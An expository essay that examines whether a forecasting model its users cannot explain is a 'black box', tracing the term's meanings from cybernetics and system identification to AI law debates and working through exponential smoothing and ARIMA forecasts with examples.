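# Opacity and interpretability: is a model that its users cannot explain a black box?

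## The question and the terms it needs

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people know but whose inner workings they don't. In statistics and artificial intelligence, the term is usually a complaint that people have to act on a model's predictions without being able to say how the model produced them. The complaint covers both models that their users cannot explain but their builders can, and models that nobody can explain.

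Suppose an analyst at a company sends the managers a forecast of next month's sales for each product, which they use to plan production and stock. The managers cannot say how the analyst's model computed the figures, and they call the model a black box. The analyst can write the whole calculation on one page. Anyone with that page, the sales history and a calculator would get the same numbers.

The company is invented, but real ones come close to it. Fildes and Goodwin (2021), in *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems*, studied the British subsidiary of an American pharmaceutical firm, where staff forecast monthly demand with off-the-shelf software. It used standard methods, including exponential smoothing, which moves the last forecast a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest observation. Yet one of the firm's forecasters told the researchers, "I don't know how it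 calculates". Some managers held qualifications in applying statistics to business problems, but they had no training in forecasting methods. The software gave no explanation of its forecasts, and the firm had lost the manual long before.

Writers on forecasting use the label "black box" for cases like this. The textbook chapter *Human judgment* notes that decision-makers often find statistical models hard to understand, and calls the models black boxes. HeiCAD's *Usage of AI in Sales Forecasting*, a project page from the university in Düsseldorf, uses the label differently. It describes AI methods that forecast sales very accurately and are black boxes insofar as their forecasts "cannot be explained, cannot be justified". Here the obstacle lies in the methods, so a manager with better training would still face it.

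Does "black box" describe a model, or the relation between a model and the people who use it? If it describes the model, the managers in the invented company are wrong, because a calculation that fits on one page is about as open as a calculation can be. If it describes a relation, the managers and the analyst are both right, because the model is a black box to the managers but not to the analyst. "Is this model a black box?" would then be an incomplete question, like asking whether a town is far away without saying from where.

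Ordinary usage does not settle whether such a model is a black box. Merriam-Webster's entry for *black box* covers both a device whose mechanism is "hidden from or mysterious to the user" and, more broadly, anything with unknown internal workings. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, treats opacity as "a property of the relation between a person and a system", and points out that a system can be opaque to a user and not to its programmer. But Müller keeps the phrase "black box" for systems that the experts cannot explain either. One can therefore agree that the model is opaque to the managers and still not call it a black box.

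### Models, and the people who build and use them

Here, a model is a rule for computing a prediction. The numbers it uses are its inputs, and the prediction is its output. In the invented company, the inputs are past monthly sales and the output is a prediction of next month's sales. Forecasters call this a time-series forecast because they compute it from past values of the quantity they are predicting. They can add other inputs, such as the date of a planned promotion.

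OTexts' *The basic steps in a forecasting task*, part of an online textbook, describes a model as an artificial construct that rests on assumptions and usually has one or more parameters. A parameter is a number that the analyst sets from past data and that determines how the model turns inputs into outputs. In exponential smoothing, the important parameter is the fraction of the last error that the forecaster uses to correct the next forecast. Suppose the forecast for March was 1,000 boxes and the company sold 1,100. The forecast for April would be 1,020 with a fraction of 0.2, and 1,090 with a fraction of 0.9. At 0.9, the forecasts would closely follow every rise and fall in sales. *Exponential Smoothing Forecasting*, a set of teaching notes, puts the usual range at about 0.1 to 0.3, since much of any month's error is random and a larger correction would mostly react to noise.

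A neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, has parameters too. A large network may have billions, and someone who knew the value of every parameter would still have almost no idea why the network gave a particular output.

Fitting a model is different from using it. To fit the smoothing model, the analyst runs it on past months with known sales, compares its forecasts with the actual sales, and keeps the fraction that gave the smallest errors. To use the model, the analyst keeps that fraction fixed, enters the latest month's sales and reads off the forecast. OTexts lists fitting and using a model as separate steps in forecasting, and adds that analysts can properly judge a model's performance only after the data for the forecast period have come in.

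People who work in machine learning call fitting a model "training". According to an article in The Conversation, an algorithm, or set of procedures, finds patterns in a large set of examples, and the result is a model. If the examples are pictures of dogs, the model can take a new picture and mark whether and where there is a dog in it. People use the model but may never see the algorithm or the examples.

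This matters for opacity because a person can follow how a model is used without following how it was fitted. A manager might check the step from 1,000 to 1,020 on paper and still wonder why the fraction is 0.2 and not 0.3. The analyst can explain that too, with a spreadsheet of past errors. Deep neural networks pass data through many layers of calculation, and humans cannot, in any reasonable time, follow either the computations of training or the ones that lead from a given input to an output. Doboszewski and Elder (2026) cite the philosophers Beisbart and Räz for this point in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*.

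The analyst is the person who chose, fitted and maintains the model. A user is someone who acts on its output without having built it. In forecasting, the users are mostly managers. Feddersen (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, describes the usual arrangement, in which software generates a statistical forecast and managers then adjust it by hand and sign it off. At the pharmaceutical firm, fifteen product managers did this with colleagues from finance and marketing in 17 review meetings every month.

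Whether someone is an analyst or a user depends on what they have done with the model, and a job title can mislead. The firm's three logistics managers were users of their forecasting software, because its methods came from a vendor, and at least one forecaster at the firm could not explain it. They must still have looked like analysts to the product managers, because they produced the initial forecasts for around 350 stock items. The invented company is simpler than the real one in this respect, since someone there does understand the model.

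"User" also has a wider sense in the literature. Müller includes people affected by a decision, such as a customer whose credit card application a bank rejects based on its system's output. The bank could perhaps find out the reasons but may choose not to tell the customer. The managers are in a better position, because nobody is withholding the calculation from them and they can overrule the figure if they don't believe it.

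### Opacity, transparency, interpretability, explanation

Four more words need working definitions.

- **Opacity:** a model is opaque to a person who cannot explain how it turns inputs into outputs. It is opaque to its users if the people who rely on it cannot explain it though others can, and opaque to experts if no one can, even with full access to its code, parameters and data.
- **Transparency:** the availability of a model's workings to a given person, through disclosure, display or explanation.
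- **Interpretability:** the degree to which a person can understand how a model turns inputs into outputs.
- **Explanation:** an account, in words, numbers or pictures, of how or why a model produced its output.

Authors use all of these terms inconsistently, and many say so. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some writers separate interpretability from explainability while others treat the two as the same, often following the intuitions of their own discipline. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with people from industry and universities. In 10 of the 15 interviews, interpretability meant understanding the model itself, including its inner workings. Participants used explainability more broadly. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) warns that in medicine the distinctions matter once a clinical or regulatory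 reviewer asks what a specific claim about a model means.

Whether the managers' model is transparent depends on the definition of "transparency". *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of large language models, ties transparency to disclosure: the developer publishes the parameters, and users can observe whatever else the system does, such as filtering. By that standard, the analyst makes the sales model transparent by handing over the page. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) also requires the workings to be accessible and understandable to "humans without technical background". A page of algebra that the managers cannot read would not meet this standard. Feddersen borrows a definition from automation research, in which transparency is the extent to which operators know the system's inner workings or logic. By this definition, an afternoon of teaching could make the sales model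 transparent without any change to the model.

"Interpretability" has the same problem. *Tracing the Data Trail* treats it as an inherent quality of the model, which designers build in and which often serves AI experts or auditors. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* makes it depend on what experts in the domain of the outputs can understand. For a sales forecast, the relevant expert would be the sales manager, so a model that any statistician finds trivial could rate as poorly interpretable. The working definition above leaves open whether interpretability belongs to the model alone or varies with the person, because that question is part of the dispute over "black box".

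### What depends on the answer

The two kinds of opacity call for different remedies. Jenna Burrell made this point in an influential 2016 account, which *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) restates. Burrell distinguished opacity caused by corporate or state secrecy, opacity caused by technical illiteracy (the gap between people who write code and people who do not), and opacity that machine learning algorithms produce at scale. She wanted to match each kind to measures that could prevent harm. Disclosure addresses secrecy, but it does little for the managers, who would not understand the analyst's page even if they had it.

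Teaching might help the managers. Andrew Boyd, writing for practitioners in INFORMS's *Overcoming Obstacles* (2010), recommends working through examples with people who have no experience of forecasting, so that they learn what it can and cannot do. Sometimes a short explanation is enough. In one of Boyd's examples, a chart of forecast car rentals at an airport contains a figure for week 15 that looks like an obvious mistake, but the forecaster had allowed for a large convention in town. Most decision-makers would accept the number once they heard that.

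A better display is another possibility. Feddersen built one that splits each sales forecast into a trend level, a weekly cycle, a yearly cycle and the effect of events, so that users can see the parts that add up to the total. Neither the lesson nor the display requires changing how the model calculates.

If a model is opaque even to experts, nobody can explain it to its users. A company can wait for research in explainable AI, which The Conversation describes as a field that is trying to develop algorithms people can understand better, or it can replace the model. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) suggests that companies lose less by replacing the model than people tend to assume. Whoever chooses the algorithm controls how opaque it is, and the difference in performance between opaque and explainable models is often small. There may be exceptions, and even a small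 loss of accuracy may be expensive for a company that sells perishable goods. Still, anyone who says that the opaque model was unavoidable bears some burden of proof.

The problem and the remedy do not always match. Boyd also advises forecasters to consider simpler methods, arguing that many forecast about as well as sophisticated ones and that people accept forecasts more readily when they have some idea where the forecasts come from. Following this advice could mean replacing a model that its makers understand perfectly well.

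Some models fall in between. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) observes that a person may be competent in principle to understand a machine but fail in practice, because it has too many connections and weights for anyone to go through. More teaching would not help that person much. A smoothing model with a single parameter is nowhere near this complex, but a sales forecast that combines many interacting inputs could be closer.

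Even so, a wrong diagnosis can waste money. Suppose the directors of the invented company hear "black box", conclude that nobody can explain the model, and buy a new system. They will have discarded a model that their own analyst could explain, and the managers may well be unable to explain the new system either. The opposite mistake would be to send the managers on a course about a neural network that its own developers cannot explain. The managers might learn the vocabulary, but they still could not explain the forecast for April.

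## What people have meant by "black box"

"Black box" has at least five meanings in current use, and the same model can be a black box under some of them but not others. Directors who hear the phrase and conclude that nobody can explain a model are relying on one of these meanings. Radar engineers used the phrase in the Second World War for equipment that their colleagues had built. It later spread to cybernetics, control engineering, law and machine learning, and people in each field changed its meaning.

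### Describing a system from the outside

The historian Peter Galison traces the phrase's popularity to the Radiation Laboratory at MIT, where engineers housed amplifiers, receivers and filters in black-speckled cases. An engineer who wired one case to another needed to know what signal each would put out for a given input, but not how the circuit inside worked.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, also at MIT, was working on a device for aiming anti-aircraft guns. It had to predict where an enemy plane would be when the shell arrived, although nobody on the ground could know what the pilot was thinking. Wiener came to treat the pilot as a kind of mechanism whose next moves one could predict statistically from earlier ones. An analyst who forecasts sales from past sales treats customers in much the same way.

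These ideas contributed to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In a 1956 textbook, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby asked readers to imagine a sealed device from an alien source. An experimenter flips its switches, pushes its buttons and writes down what happens, such as a change in the sound or a rise in temperature. With a long enough record, the experimenter may be able to predict what each switch will do, but cannot determine from the record what is inside, because Claude Shannon had shown that indefinitely many different electrical networks can produce the same outward behavior.

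Bunge (1963), in *A General Black Box Theory*, put this approach into mathematical form. Channels connect a box to its environment, and a general formula gives the box's response to any stimulus. Bunge worked through boxes that transmit a stimulus perfectly, weaken it or amplify it. The theory applies to physical, biological and social systems, so a market could be a box. Bunge called the theory "superficial" because it takes no account of the box's structure or of what the stimuli and responses are. Bunge wanted to find out what such an approach could and could not do.

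In *Phenomenological Theories*, Bunge compares scientific theories to boxes with dials on the outside. The dials stand for things people can observe or measure, such as temperature, and the pieces inside stand for hypothetical ones, such as atomic weight. A black box theory has only the dials. Thermodynamics is one of Bunge's examples, though a physicist who uses it may know a great deal about atoms.

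In this use, "black box" describes a way of studying something, and the person studying it may know what is inside. Software testers often check a program's outputs without reading code that they are free to read. Doboszewski and Elder mention a similar practice in cosmology, described by the philosopher Meskhidze, in which researchers deliberately treat a model as a black box so they can ignore details they think don't matter for their purpose.

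Ashby went further and argued that all real objects are black boxes, because nobody fully knows what is inside them. Even a bicycle depends on forces between atoms that no rider inspects. If Ashby was right, the managers' sales model is a black box, but so is every other real object, and calling the model one is no longer a criticism.

### Fitting a model without knowledge of the process

"Black box" has a more technical meaning in system identification, the branch of engineering that builds mathematical models of systems from measurements. Engineers in this field classify a model by how much they knew about the system when they built the model.

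Suppose an engineer wants to predict the water level in a tank that a pump fills and a pipe drains. The engineer can build a white-box model by deriving the equation from the laws of physics and using known values for quantities such as the size of the tank and the width of the pipe. If one of the values is unknown, such as the resistance in the pipe, the engineer can estimate it from measurements, which makes the model a grey-box model. To build a black-box model, the engineer takes a general-purpose equation that relates recent pump settings and water levels to the next level, and adjusts its coefficients until it fits the data.

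Enqvist, in the Linköping University lecture *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems*, defines black-box models as having a generic structure that engineers can use in many domains and parameters with no physical interpretation. Ljung's (2007) definition, in *Some Aspects on Nonlinear System Identification*, depends more on the modeler, who estimates the model from data "without using any specific insights into how the data were generated". Ljung adds that models can be many shades of grey, depending on how much insight the modeler used.

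Engineers do not regard black-box models as a last resort. Ikonen and Najim, in *Dynamic Systems*, attribute the popularity of black-box models in process control to their simplicity. *Black- and white-box approaches for cascaded tanks benchmark system identification* (2018) compares models of a real system of water tanks, and the simplest ones, which were linear black-box models, predicted well. Someone who knows the phrase only from discussions of AI would expect black-box models to be the complicated ones.

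Enqvist's lecture includes a black-box model with all of its numbers. Leaving out the random error, it is:

y(t) = 1.078 · y(t−1) − 0.9565 · y(t−2) + 0.7663 · u(t−2)

Here y is the system's output, u is its input, and t counts seconds. If the output was 10 one second ago and 8 two seconds ago, and the input two seconds ago was 5, the model predicts an output of 6.96 now. The software also reports how uncertain each coefficient is. Enqvist picked this equation from many candidates of the same type by comparing how much variation in the output each one left unexplained, and later found a different type that fitted better. Nothing about the model is hidden, but it is a black-box model because nobody derived the 1.078 from a spring, a valve or any other part of the system.

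The same category also contains models that are very hard to understand. Ljung lists neural networks among the black-box structures. Schoukens and Ljung (2019), in *Nonlinear System Identification*, warn that black-box models of nonlinear systems can have so many terms that the behavior they describe is hard to grasp intuitively. They also discuss ways of searching such models for simpler structure. These engineers can use "black-box model" for both an equation with three coefficients and a network with an enormous number of them, even though only the network is hard to follow.

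Many sales forecasts come from ARIMA models, which are linear models that use past values, past errors and the differences between successive values. Statisticians also call them Box-Jenkins models, after George Box and Gwilym Jenkins. Durbin (2004), in *Introduction to state space time series analysis*, calls the Box-Jenkins method a "black box" approach because the data alone determine the model, without regard to the structure that produced the data.

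Durbin illustrates the alternative with monthly numbers of car drivers killed or seriously injured on British roads from 1969 to 1984. In the state space approach, which Durbin favors, the analyst builds a separate part of the model for each thing that might affect the numbers: a slowly changing trend, a winter peak, outside factors such as the price of petrol, and the sudden drop when a seat belt law took effect in 1983. A Box-Jenkins analyst instead removes the trend and the seasons by subtracting earlier values from later ones, then looks for an equation that fits what is left. Durbin complains that this search can end in several quite different models that fit equally well, the same trouble Ashby's experimenter had with the sealed device.

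Durbin was arguing for a rival method, so "black box" is partly a criticism here. But Durbin also points out that one can rewrite any ARIMA model as a state space model, so the label cannot depend on the form of the equation alone. MathWorks makes a widely used engineering package, and its *Black-Box Modeling* includes state space models, too, among its simplest black-box structures, because a user can estimate one by specifying little more than its number of internal states. Two analysts could therefore arrive at the same equation, one by reasoning about how customers buy and the other by trying equations until one fitted, and only the second would have a black-box model in the engineers' sense.

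Writers in other fields give ARIMA the opposite label. *Review of Time Series Forecasting Methods and Their Applications to Particle Accelerators* (2022) credits ARIMA with "high interpretability" and contrasts it with the black-box nature of many deep learning models. This is compatible with Durbin's view, because his label is about what the modeler assumed about the source of the data, while the review's is about whether people can understand the model.

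### The model and the process it models

"Black box" can thus describe either a model or the real-world process it models. For a sales forecast, the process is everything that leads customers to buy, such as running out of the product, noticing a promotion, or finding that a competitor has raised its prices. An ARIMA model of past sales contains none of this, so an analyst may know every coefficient and still have no idea why sales rose in March.

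The managers may well know why, because they talk to customers and planned the promotion themselves. In that case, both the managers and the analyst could complain about a black box. The managers would mean the model, which they do not understand, while the analyst would mean the market, whose workings are missing from the equation and perhaps unknown to the analyst too.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes a similar distinction in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She notes that when researchers offer an "explanation" of a black box, they mean an account of how the model works, not how the world works.

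People can also know the physics of a process without understanding their model of it. Doboszewski and Elder argue this about simulations of the hot plasma around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the center of our galaxy. They consider the simulations opaque, in the sense that the people who make them do not fully understand why the simulations succeed in some respects and fail in others. An engineer would presumably still place them towards the white end of the scale, because researchers build them from physical theory.

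Leaving out the process can cause practical problems even when everyone understands the model. Schoukens and Ljung strongly warn engineers against using a nonlinear model outside the range of its data unless they have physical insight into what happens there. Similarly, if the company halves its price for the first time, the analyst's familiarity with the sales model's coefficients gives no reason to expect the old pattern to continue.

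### Secret models, and models too complicated for anyone

In debates about AI and the law, "black box" nearly always refers to the model. Rudin defines a black box model as a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary, meaning that its owner keeps it secret. These obstacles are very different, since publishing a model would end its secrecy without making it less complicated.

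Rudin's main example of secrecy is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool that estimates how likely a person is to be arrested after release. American courts use it in bail and parole decisions. Experts designed it using surveys and their own knowledge, without any standard machine learning algorithm. Rudin concludes from its documentation that people could understand COMPAS if its owner disclosed it, but disclosure would reveal a trade secret.

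Because COMPAS's workings are secret, outsiders have had to guess at them from its scores. The news organization ProPublica built a simple model that approximated COMPAS, found that this model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that this does not follow, because an approximation can reproduce a model's outputs while relying on different inputs. COMPAS may not depend on race except through age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. Rudin also suspects that many judges don't know that the score doesn't account for how serious the current crime is.

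Rudin says that COMPAS is not a black box of the complicated kind, but elsewhere in the same paper uses it to illustrate the dangers of overly complicated models. It requires more than 130 factors, and if people make mistakes in 1% of their entries, more than half of all forms will contain at least one error. The two remarks are compatible if "complicated" has two meanings. A long form is easy to fill in wrongly, but a patient reader with the scoring rules could still work through it. A model is a black box through complexity only if even that reader could not follow it.

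According to Rudin, deep learning models tend to be black boxes because they are highly recursive: the results of each round of calculation feed into the next, many times over. Publishing such a model would end any secrecy about it but would not make it less complex.

When a company keeps a model secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it is also too complicated to understand. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google reported air quality using a proprietary machine learning model from the company BreezoMeter. The model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while several other models showed dangerous pollution and people were finding ash on their cars. Rudin writes that we will never find out how the model could be so wrong.

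*The Black Box Society* (2015), by the law professor Frank Pasquale, focuses on the secrecy of the algorithms that companies use in search, finance and credit scoring. Pasquale also uses "black box" in its other everyday sense, a recording device like the one on an aircraft, to argue that companies keep detailed records of people who cannot find out how those records are used. Pasquale treats technical complexity as adding to the secrecy, which is probably realistic for large financial firms but makes it harder to tell which of the two causes the harm.

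### Workings that users do not understand

Popular definitions are broader. Merriam-Webster's covers a secret model, a neural network, and a published formula that the user has never learned to read. The glossary of Rutgers University's AI Ethics Lab applies the phrase to AI systems whose workings are "opaque or not understandable to users and observers". Neither definition requires that experts also be unable to understand the system.

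This makes the popular sense of the term easy to satisfy. Most drivers could not explain an automatic gearbox, though any decent mechanic could. The popular sense also leaves open which users count. If only one manager out of fifteen has studied statistics and can follow the sales forecasting model, the model is a black box to the other fourteen, but the dictionary definition doesn't settle whether it is a black box overall. Doboszewski and Elder accept that an algorithm can be opaque to only some of its users, but they mostly set such cases aside because they are interested in opacity that affects everyone equally.

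People can also lose an understanding that they or their predecessors once had. The French sociologist of science Bruno Latour used the word "blackboxing" for "the way scientific and technical work is made invisible by its own success". While a machine runs well, people need to pay attention only to its inputs and outputs. Latour concluded that science and technology become more obscure the more they succeed.

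Blackboxing is a process that could make a model opaque in the popular sense without changing the model. If the analyst's forecasts are good for ten years, the managers might stop asking about them, and after the analyst retires, a successor might run the same file every month without opening it. The equation would still be just as short. Someone could still open the file, and probably would after a few bad forecasts, since a breakdown gives people a reason to look inside again.

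The pharmaceutical firm that had lost its software manual seems to be only partly a case of this. Its staff could certainly no longer look inside the software. It is less clear that this happened because the forecasts were good, since managers there often changed them by hand.

Sociologists who followed Latour's approach also expected to find more than machinery when they opened a black box. An electric car contains batteries and wiring, but it also depends on a carmaker and a lithium mine. A sales model might reflect a decision to leave out the year of a factory fire, or a finance director's preference for forecasts by product rather than by region. The coefficients don't show these choices, so an analyst could explain the whole calculation without mentioning them.

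### The uses applied to one sales model

Suppose the analyst in the invented company compares how well several equations fit past sales, and on that basis replaces exponential smoothing with an ARIMA model. The model's four coefficients and its code are in a shared folder, and the analyst can reproduce any forecast by hand. The managers can open the folder, but they would not understand its contents.

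| Use of "black box" | What makes something a black box | Does the ARIMA sales model fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Cybernetics; Bunge | People describe it by its stimuli and responses alone | The market fits, because the analyst works only from the record of sales. The model fits only for someone who judges it by its forecasts and ignores the equation. |
| System identification; Ljung, Durbin | The modeler fits it to data without using knowledge of the process | Yes. The analyst knows every coefficient, but none of them describes why customers buy. |
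| Secrecy; Rudin | The owner keeps the workings from others | No. The managers can open the folder. |
| Complexity; Rudin | No human can comprehend it | No. The analyst can work through all four coefficients. |
| Popular definitions | Its workings are hidden from its users or mysterious to them | Yes for the managers, no for the analyst. |
| Latour's blackboxing | People stop examining it because it works well | Not yet. It could happen if the forecasts stay good and nobody opens the file. |

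## A forecasting model that managers cannot explain

The managers in the invented company call its ARIMA model a black box, but they might not have objected to the exponential smoothing it replaced. One of the most common ARIMA models is exponential smoothing written in a different form, so a manager could understand one version of the calculation but not the other, even though both give the same forecast.

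### One forecast, computed twice

Suppose the forecast for last month was 100 boxes and the company sold 120. An analyst who uses exponential smoothing takes a weighted average of the two numbers:

next forecast = a × latest sales + (1 − a) × last forecast

Here a is the weight on the latest sales. With a = 0.3, latest sales of 120 and a previous forecast of 100, the new forecast is 0.3 × 120 + 0.7 × 100, or 106. The analyst could tell the managers that the new forecast is 30% what happened and 70% what the company had expected, and many of them would be satisfied.

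The analyst could also use an ARIMA(0,1,1) model, which has this formula:

next forecast = latest sales − θ × latest error

The error is the latest sales minus the forecast for that month, which is 20 here. With the parameter θ (theta) set to 0.7, the new forecast is 120 − 0.7 × 20, which is also 106.

This is no accident. Writing out the error in full gives:

latest sales − θ × (latest sales − last forecast) = (1 − θ) × latest sales + θ × last forecast

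The right-hand side is the smoothing formula with 1 − θ in place of a, so the two formulas give the same forecast whenever θ = 1 − a. If the company sells 110 boxes the following month, smoothing gives 0.3 × 110 + 0.7 × 106 = 107.2, and the ARIMA formula gives 110 − 0.7 × 4 = 107.2. They will continue to give the same forecasts as long as the analyst uses these parameters and the same starting forecast.

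Two computer programs may still give different forecasts. *ARIMA models*, a chapter in a textbook on demand forecasting, notes that the two methods produce the same forecasts if their parameters are optimal, but programs can search for the best parameter in different ways or start from different initial forecasts. *Prophet as a Reproducible Forecasting Framework* (2026) warns that such variations can lead to materially different forecasts from the same data. These variations are in how people fit the model, though, and can arise just as easily between two smoothing programs.

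The two descriptions feel very different. The smoothing formula is a compromise between two familiar numbers. The ARIMA formula starts from the latest sales and subtracts most of the surprise, and a manager may wonder why the analyst is subtracting anything after a good month. The notation adds to the confusion, because Box and Jenkins put a minus sign in front of θ, while the statistician Rob Hyndman puts a plus sign there, as in *ARIMA processes* (2001). One program can therefore report 0.7 and another −0.7 for the same model. The name is also misleading, because the "moving average" in ARIMA is not the mean of the last few months' sales, which is what many managers know by that term.

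The smoothing formula and the ARIMA formula describe the same computation. A manager who accepts the first but calls the second a black box must therefore be objecting to the description, and the analyst can meet that objection by using the smoothing formula.

The manager may also never have understood the smoothing formula and merely been comfortable with the word "average". The analyst could find out by asking what the forecast would have been if the company had sold 90 boxes, which is 97 by either formula. Someone who can work it out with only one of them understands the calculation, at least in a familiar form.

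Besides the sum, the ARIMA description comes with a statistical theory that lets the analyst calculate a range within which sales will probably fall. Hyndman credits these ranges with part of ARIMA's popularity. The smoothing formula by itself gives only the 106, but statisticians have since worked out a similar theory for exponential smoothing. The managers could therefore have the range with either description, if the analyst passes on enough of the theory.

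### What is inside other ARIMA models

ARIMA stands for "autoregressive integrated moving average", and the three numbers in brackets, usually written p, d and q, give the size of each part. ARIMA(0,1,1) has no autoregressive part. The invented company's model is larger, with four coefficients.

The autoregressive part uses the p most recent values of the series. With p = 1, a forecast might be 50 plus half of the latest month's sales. After sales of 120, that gives 110 for the next month, then 105, then 102.5, so the forecasts approach 100. An analyst can also include sales from 12 months ago to account for seasonal patterns.

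The integrated part replaces the sales figures with the changes between them. If sales were 90, 108 and 120, the changes are 18 and 12. Taking these differences removes a steady trend, because if a product gains 10 boxes every month, every change is 10. The analyst forecasts the next change and adds it to the latest sales. The number d is how many times the analyst takes differences, and Hyndman notes that it is rarely more than 2.

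The moving average part uses the q most recent errors. The effect of an unexpected event on the forecasts fades quickly if the model uses errors, and tends to linger if it uses past sales.

An ARIMA(1,1,1) model combines all three:

next forecast = latest sales + φ × latest change − θ × latest error

Suppose sales were 108 and then 120, the forecast for the latest month was 100, φ (phi) is 0.5 and θ is 0.4. The next forecast is 120 + 0.5 × 12 − 0.4 × 20, or 118. The sum is easy to check, but the coefficients are harder to interpret because the latest sales figure appears in all three terms. If the company had sold one more box, the forecast would have been 1.1 boxes higher (1 + 0.5 − 0.4), and no single coefficient gives that number. With the smoothing model, the forecast would simply have been 0.3 boxes higher.

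Other ARIMA models are simpler than exponential smoothing. ARIMA(0,1,0) without a constant forecasts that next month's sales will equal this month's. A manager may forecast this way every month without having heard of Box and Jenkins.

Choosing among these models takes more skill than running one. An analyst usually begins by plotting the sales. If the sales wander or grow, the analyst takes differences, often after a statistical test of whether this is necessary. If the swings get bigger as sales grow, the analyst may work with logarithms.

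The next step is to choose p and q. The traditional method is to look at how strongly sales correlate with sales one month earlier, two months earlier and so on. In an example from *ARIMA models*, the correlation is 0.84 at one month and 0.76 at two. But once the equation includes last month's sales, the coefficient on sales two months back is only 0.22, so the month in between accounts for most of the two-month relationship. The chapter warns that plots of such numbers rarely identify the best model, and recommends leaving the choice to software, which fits many candidates and gives each a score that rewards a close fit to past sales and penalizes extra terms. Without the penalty, the model with the most terms would always score best, because it can also fit the noise.

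The software then estimates the coefficients. If the model uses only past sales, this is ordinary regression. If it uses past errors, each error depends on a forecast that depends on earlier errors, so the software needs a starting value for the first error and a more elaborate search for the coefficients. A manager with a calculator could therefore check the 106 in a minute but would find the 0.7 harder to check.

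Finally, the analyst checks the remaining errors, which should look like noise. If positive errors tend to follow one another, the model has missed a pattern, and the analyst adds a term and fits it again. It is also sensible to hold back some recent months and test the model's forecasts against them.

*Prophet as a Reproducible Forecasting Framework* describes ARIMA's parameters as interpretable, but adds that using the method well takes a series of subjective decisions. Two competent analysts could decide differently. If a manager asks why the company uses a particular model, the truthful answer may be that it had the best score among those the software tried. That answer is complete, but I doubt it would help many managers understand the choice.

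Researchers still describe this whole family of models as transparent. *A Predict-then-Correct Loop Based on Few-Shot Continuous Contextual Bandit for Demand Forecasting* (2026) lists transparency among the reasons exponential smoothing and ARIMA remain in wide use. The models are transparent to people who can read the equations, but the managers can't.

### How, why now, and what drives sales

A manager who asks the analyst to explain the forecast of 106 could be asking how the model produced it, why it differs from last month's 100, or what makes customers buy the product.

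The analyst can answer the question of how in full, by showing the managers the formula and the two numbers that went into it.

The analyst can also say why the forecast changed. It rose by 6 because the company sold 20 boxes more than expected, and the model adds 30% of any surprise to the next forecast. If the model has more terms, the explanation is longer, but the analyst can still list how much each term added or subtracted this month and last month, and the differences will add up to the change.

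The model contains only past sales, so the analyst cannot use it to explain why customers bought the extra 20 boxes. If the cause was a promotion that has now ended, the extra sales may vanish, and the 6 boxes that the model added to the forecast will be a mistake. A manager who knows about the promotion and calls the model a black box may mean that it ignores such causes, and would learn from a course on ARIMA that this is true.

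Some complaints about opacity are therefore requests for causes. A simple test is to give the manager the formula and a worked example. If the manager can then reproduce the forecast and is still dissatisfied, more detail about the calculation is unlikely to help.

The analyst could try to meet the request by adding inputs. *A Predict-then-Correct Loop* cites early work on retail forecasting that identified promotions, competitors' actions, weather and holidays as important drivers of demand. With a promotion term in the model, the analyst might be able to say that promotions have coincided with 18 extra boxes a month. But if the company runs promotions only in December, the analyst can't use the sales history to separate their effect from that of Christmas. Green and Armstrong (2015) argue in *Simple versus complex forecasting* that there is little reason to expect regression on non-experimental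 data to identify causes, however large the dataset. To learn what a promotion does, the company might have to run one in some stores and not in others.

In *Foresight*, a journal for practitioners, Trevor Sidery (2025) sorts these requests into demands for explanations of a forecast's methods, components, drivers and errors. Methods correspond to the question of how, drivers to the question about the market, and components help to show why a forecast changed. Sidery adds that business users mean different things by explainability, which can affect which models a forecaster uses. Elard (2025), in *Explanations vs. Explainability*, replies that people are slow to trust and adopt models with no direct link to business drivers. If so, people would resist a plain ARIMA model however well the analyst explained the arithmetic.

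A manager may also want to know why last month's forecast was 20 boxes too low, and sometimes there is no reason that anyone could have found in advance. Goodwin, Hoover and colleagues (2023), in *Business forecasting methods*, describe a company that expected errors below 20% although its past demand was largely random. To satisfy that company, an explanation of the model would also have had to cover how much of the demand was unpredictable.

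Adding drivers does not always win users over either. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2022), in *Commentary on Making Forecasting More Trustworthy*, recall a model that two British Gas analysts described in 1982. It forecast daily gas demand from the day of the week, the previous day's demand and the temperature forecast for the next day. Those are sensible drivers, and the forecasts were very accurate on most days. But the operational staff did not understand the model and doubted that it worked, because they remembered its occasional large errors. Those errors were also the expensive ones, so the staff had a reasonable concern unrelated to how the model calculated its forecasts.

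### Evidence that users cannot explain their models

The best-documented case is in *Analyzing Quantitative Models* (Armstrong and Shapiro, 1974), which evaluated a set of commercial models for a large American drinks company. The paper calls the models FAITH and the company National Beverage, both pseudonyms. FAITH started from how often customers switched between brands and predicted how market share would change if the company changed, for example, its prices or advertising. It was not a time-series method. National Beverage had subscribed to FAITH for almost six years, at about $100,000 a year.

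Armstrong and Shapiro arranged group and individual interviews with people at all levels of the marketing division and in related staff groups. Two interviewers attended each interview and took separate notes. The company could not find any user who claimed to understand adequately how FAITH worked. One user said, "No one can explain FAITH to me."

When Green and Armstrong retold the story four decades later, they wrote that "several analysts" could not explain the model and that the vendor had provided courses on the method. The 1974 article refers only to users and does not mention courses. If the later account is right, the case is worse for the vendor, because even analysts could not explain the model after the vendor had provided courses. Either way, the people at National Beverage count as users here because they had not built the model.

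The managers did not understand FAITH, but the top two levels of management still believed that it predicted better than the product managers did. The middle and lower levels believed the opposite. Top management had told the lower-level managers to use FAITH, so they commonly changed the inputs until its output matched what they had already decided, and then presented the result to their superiors.

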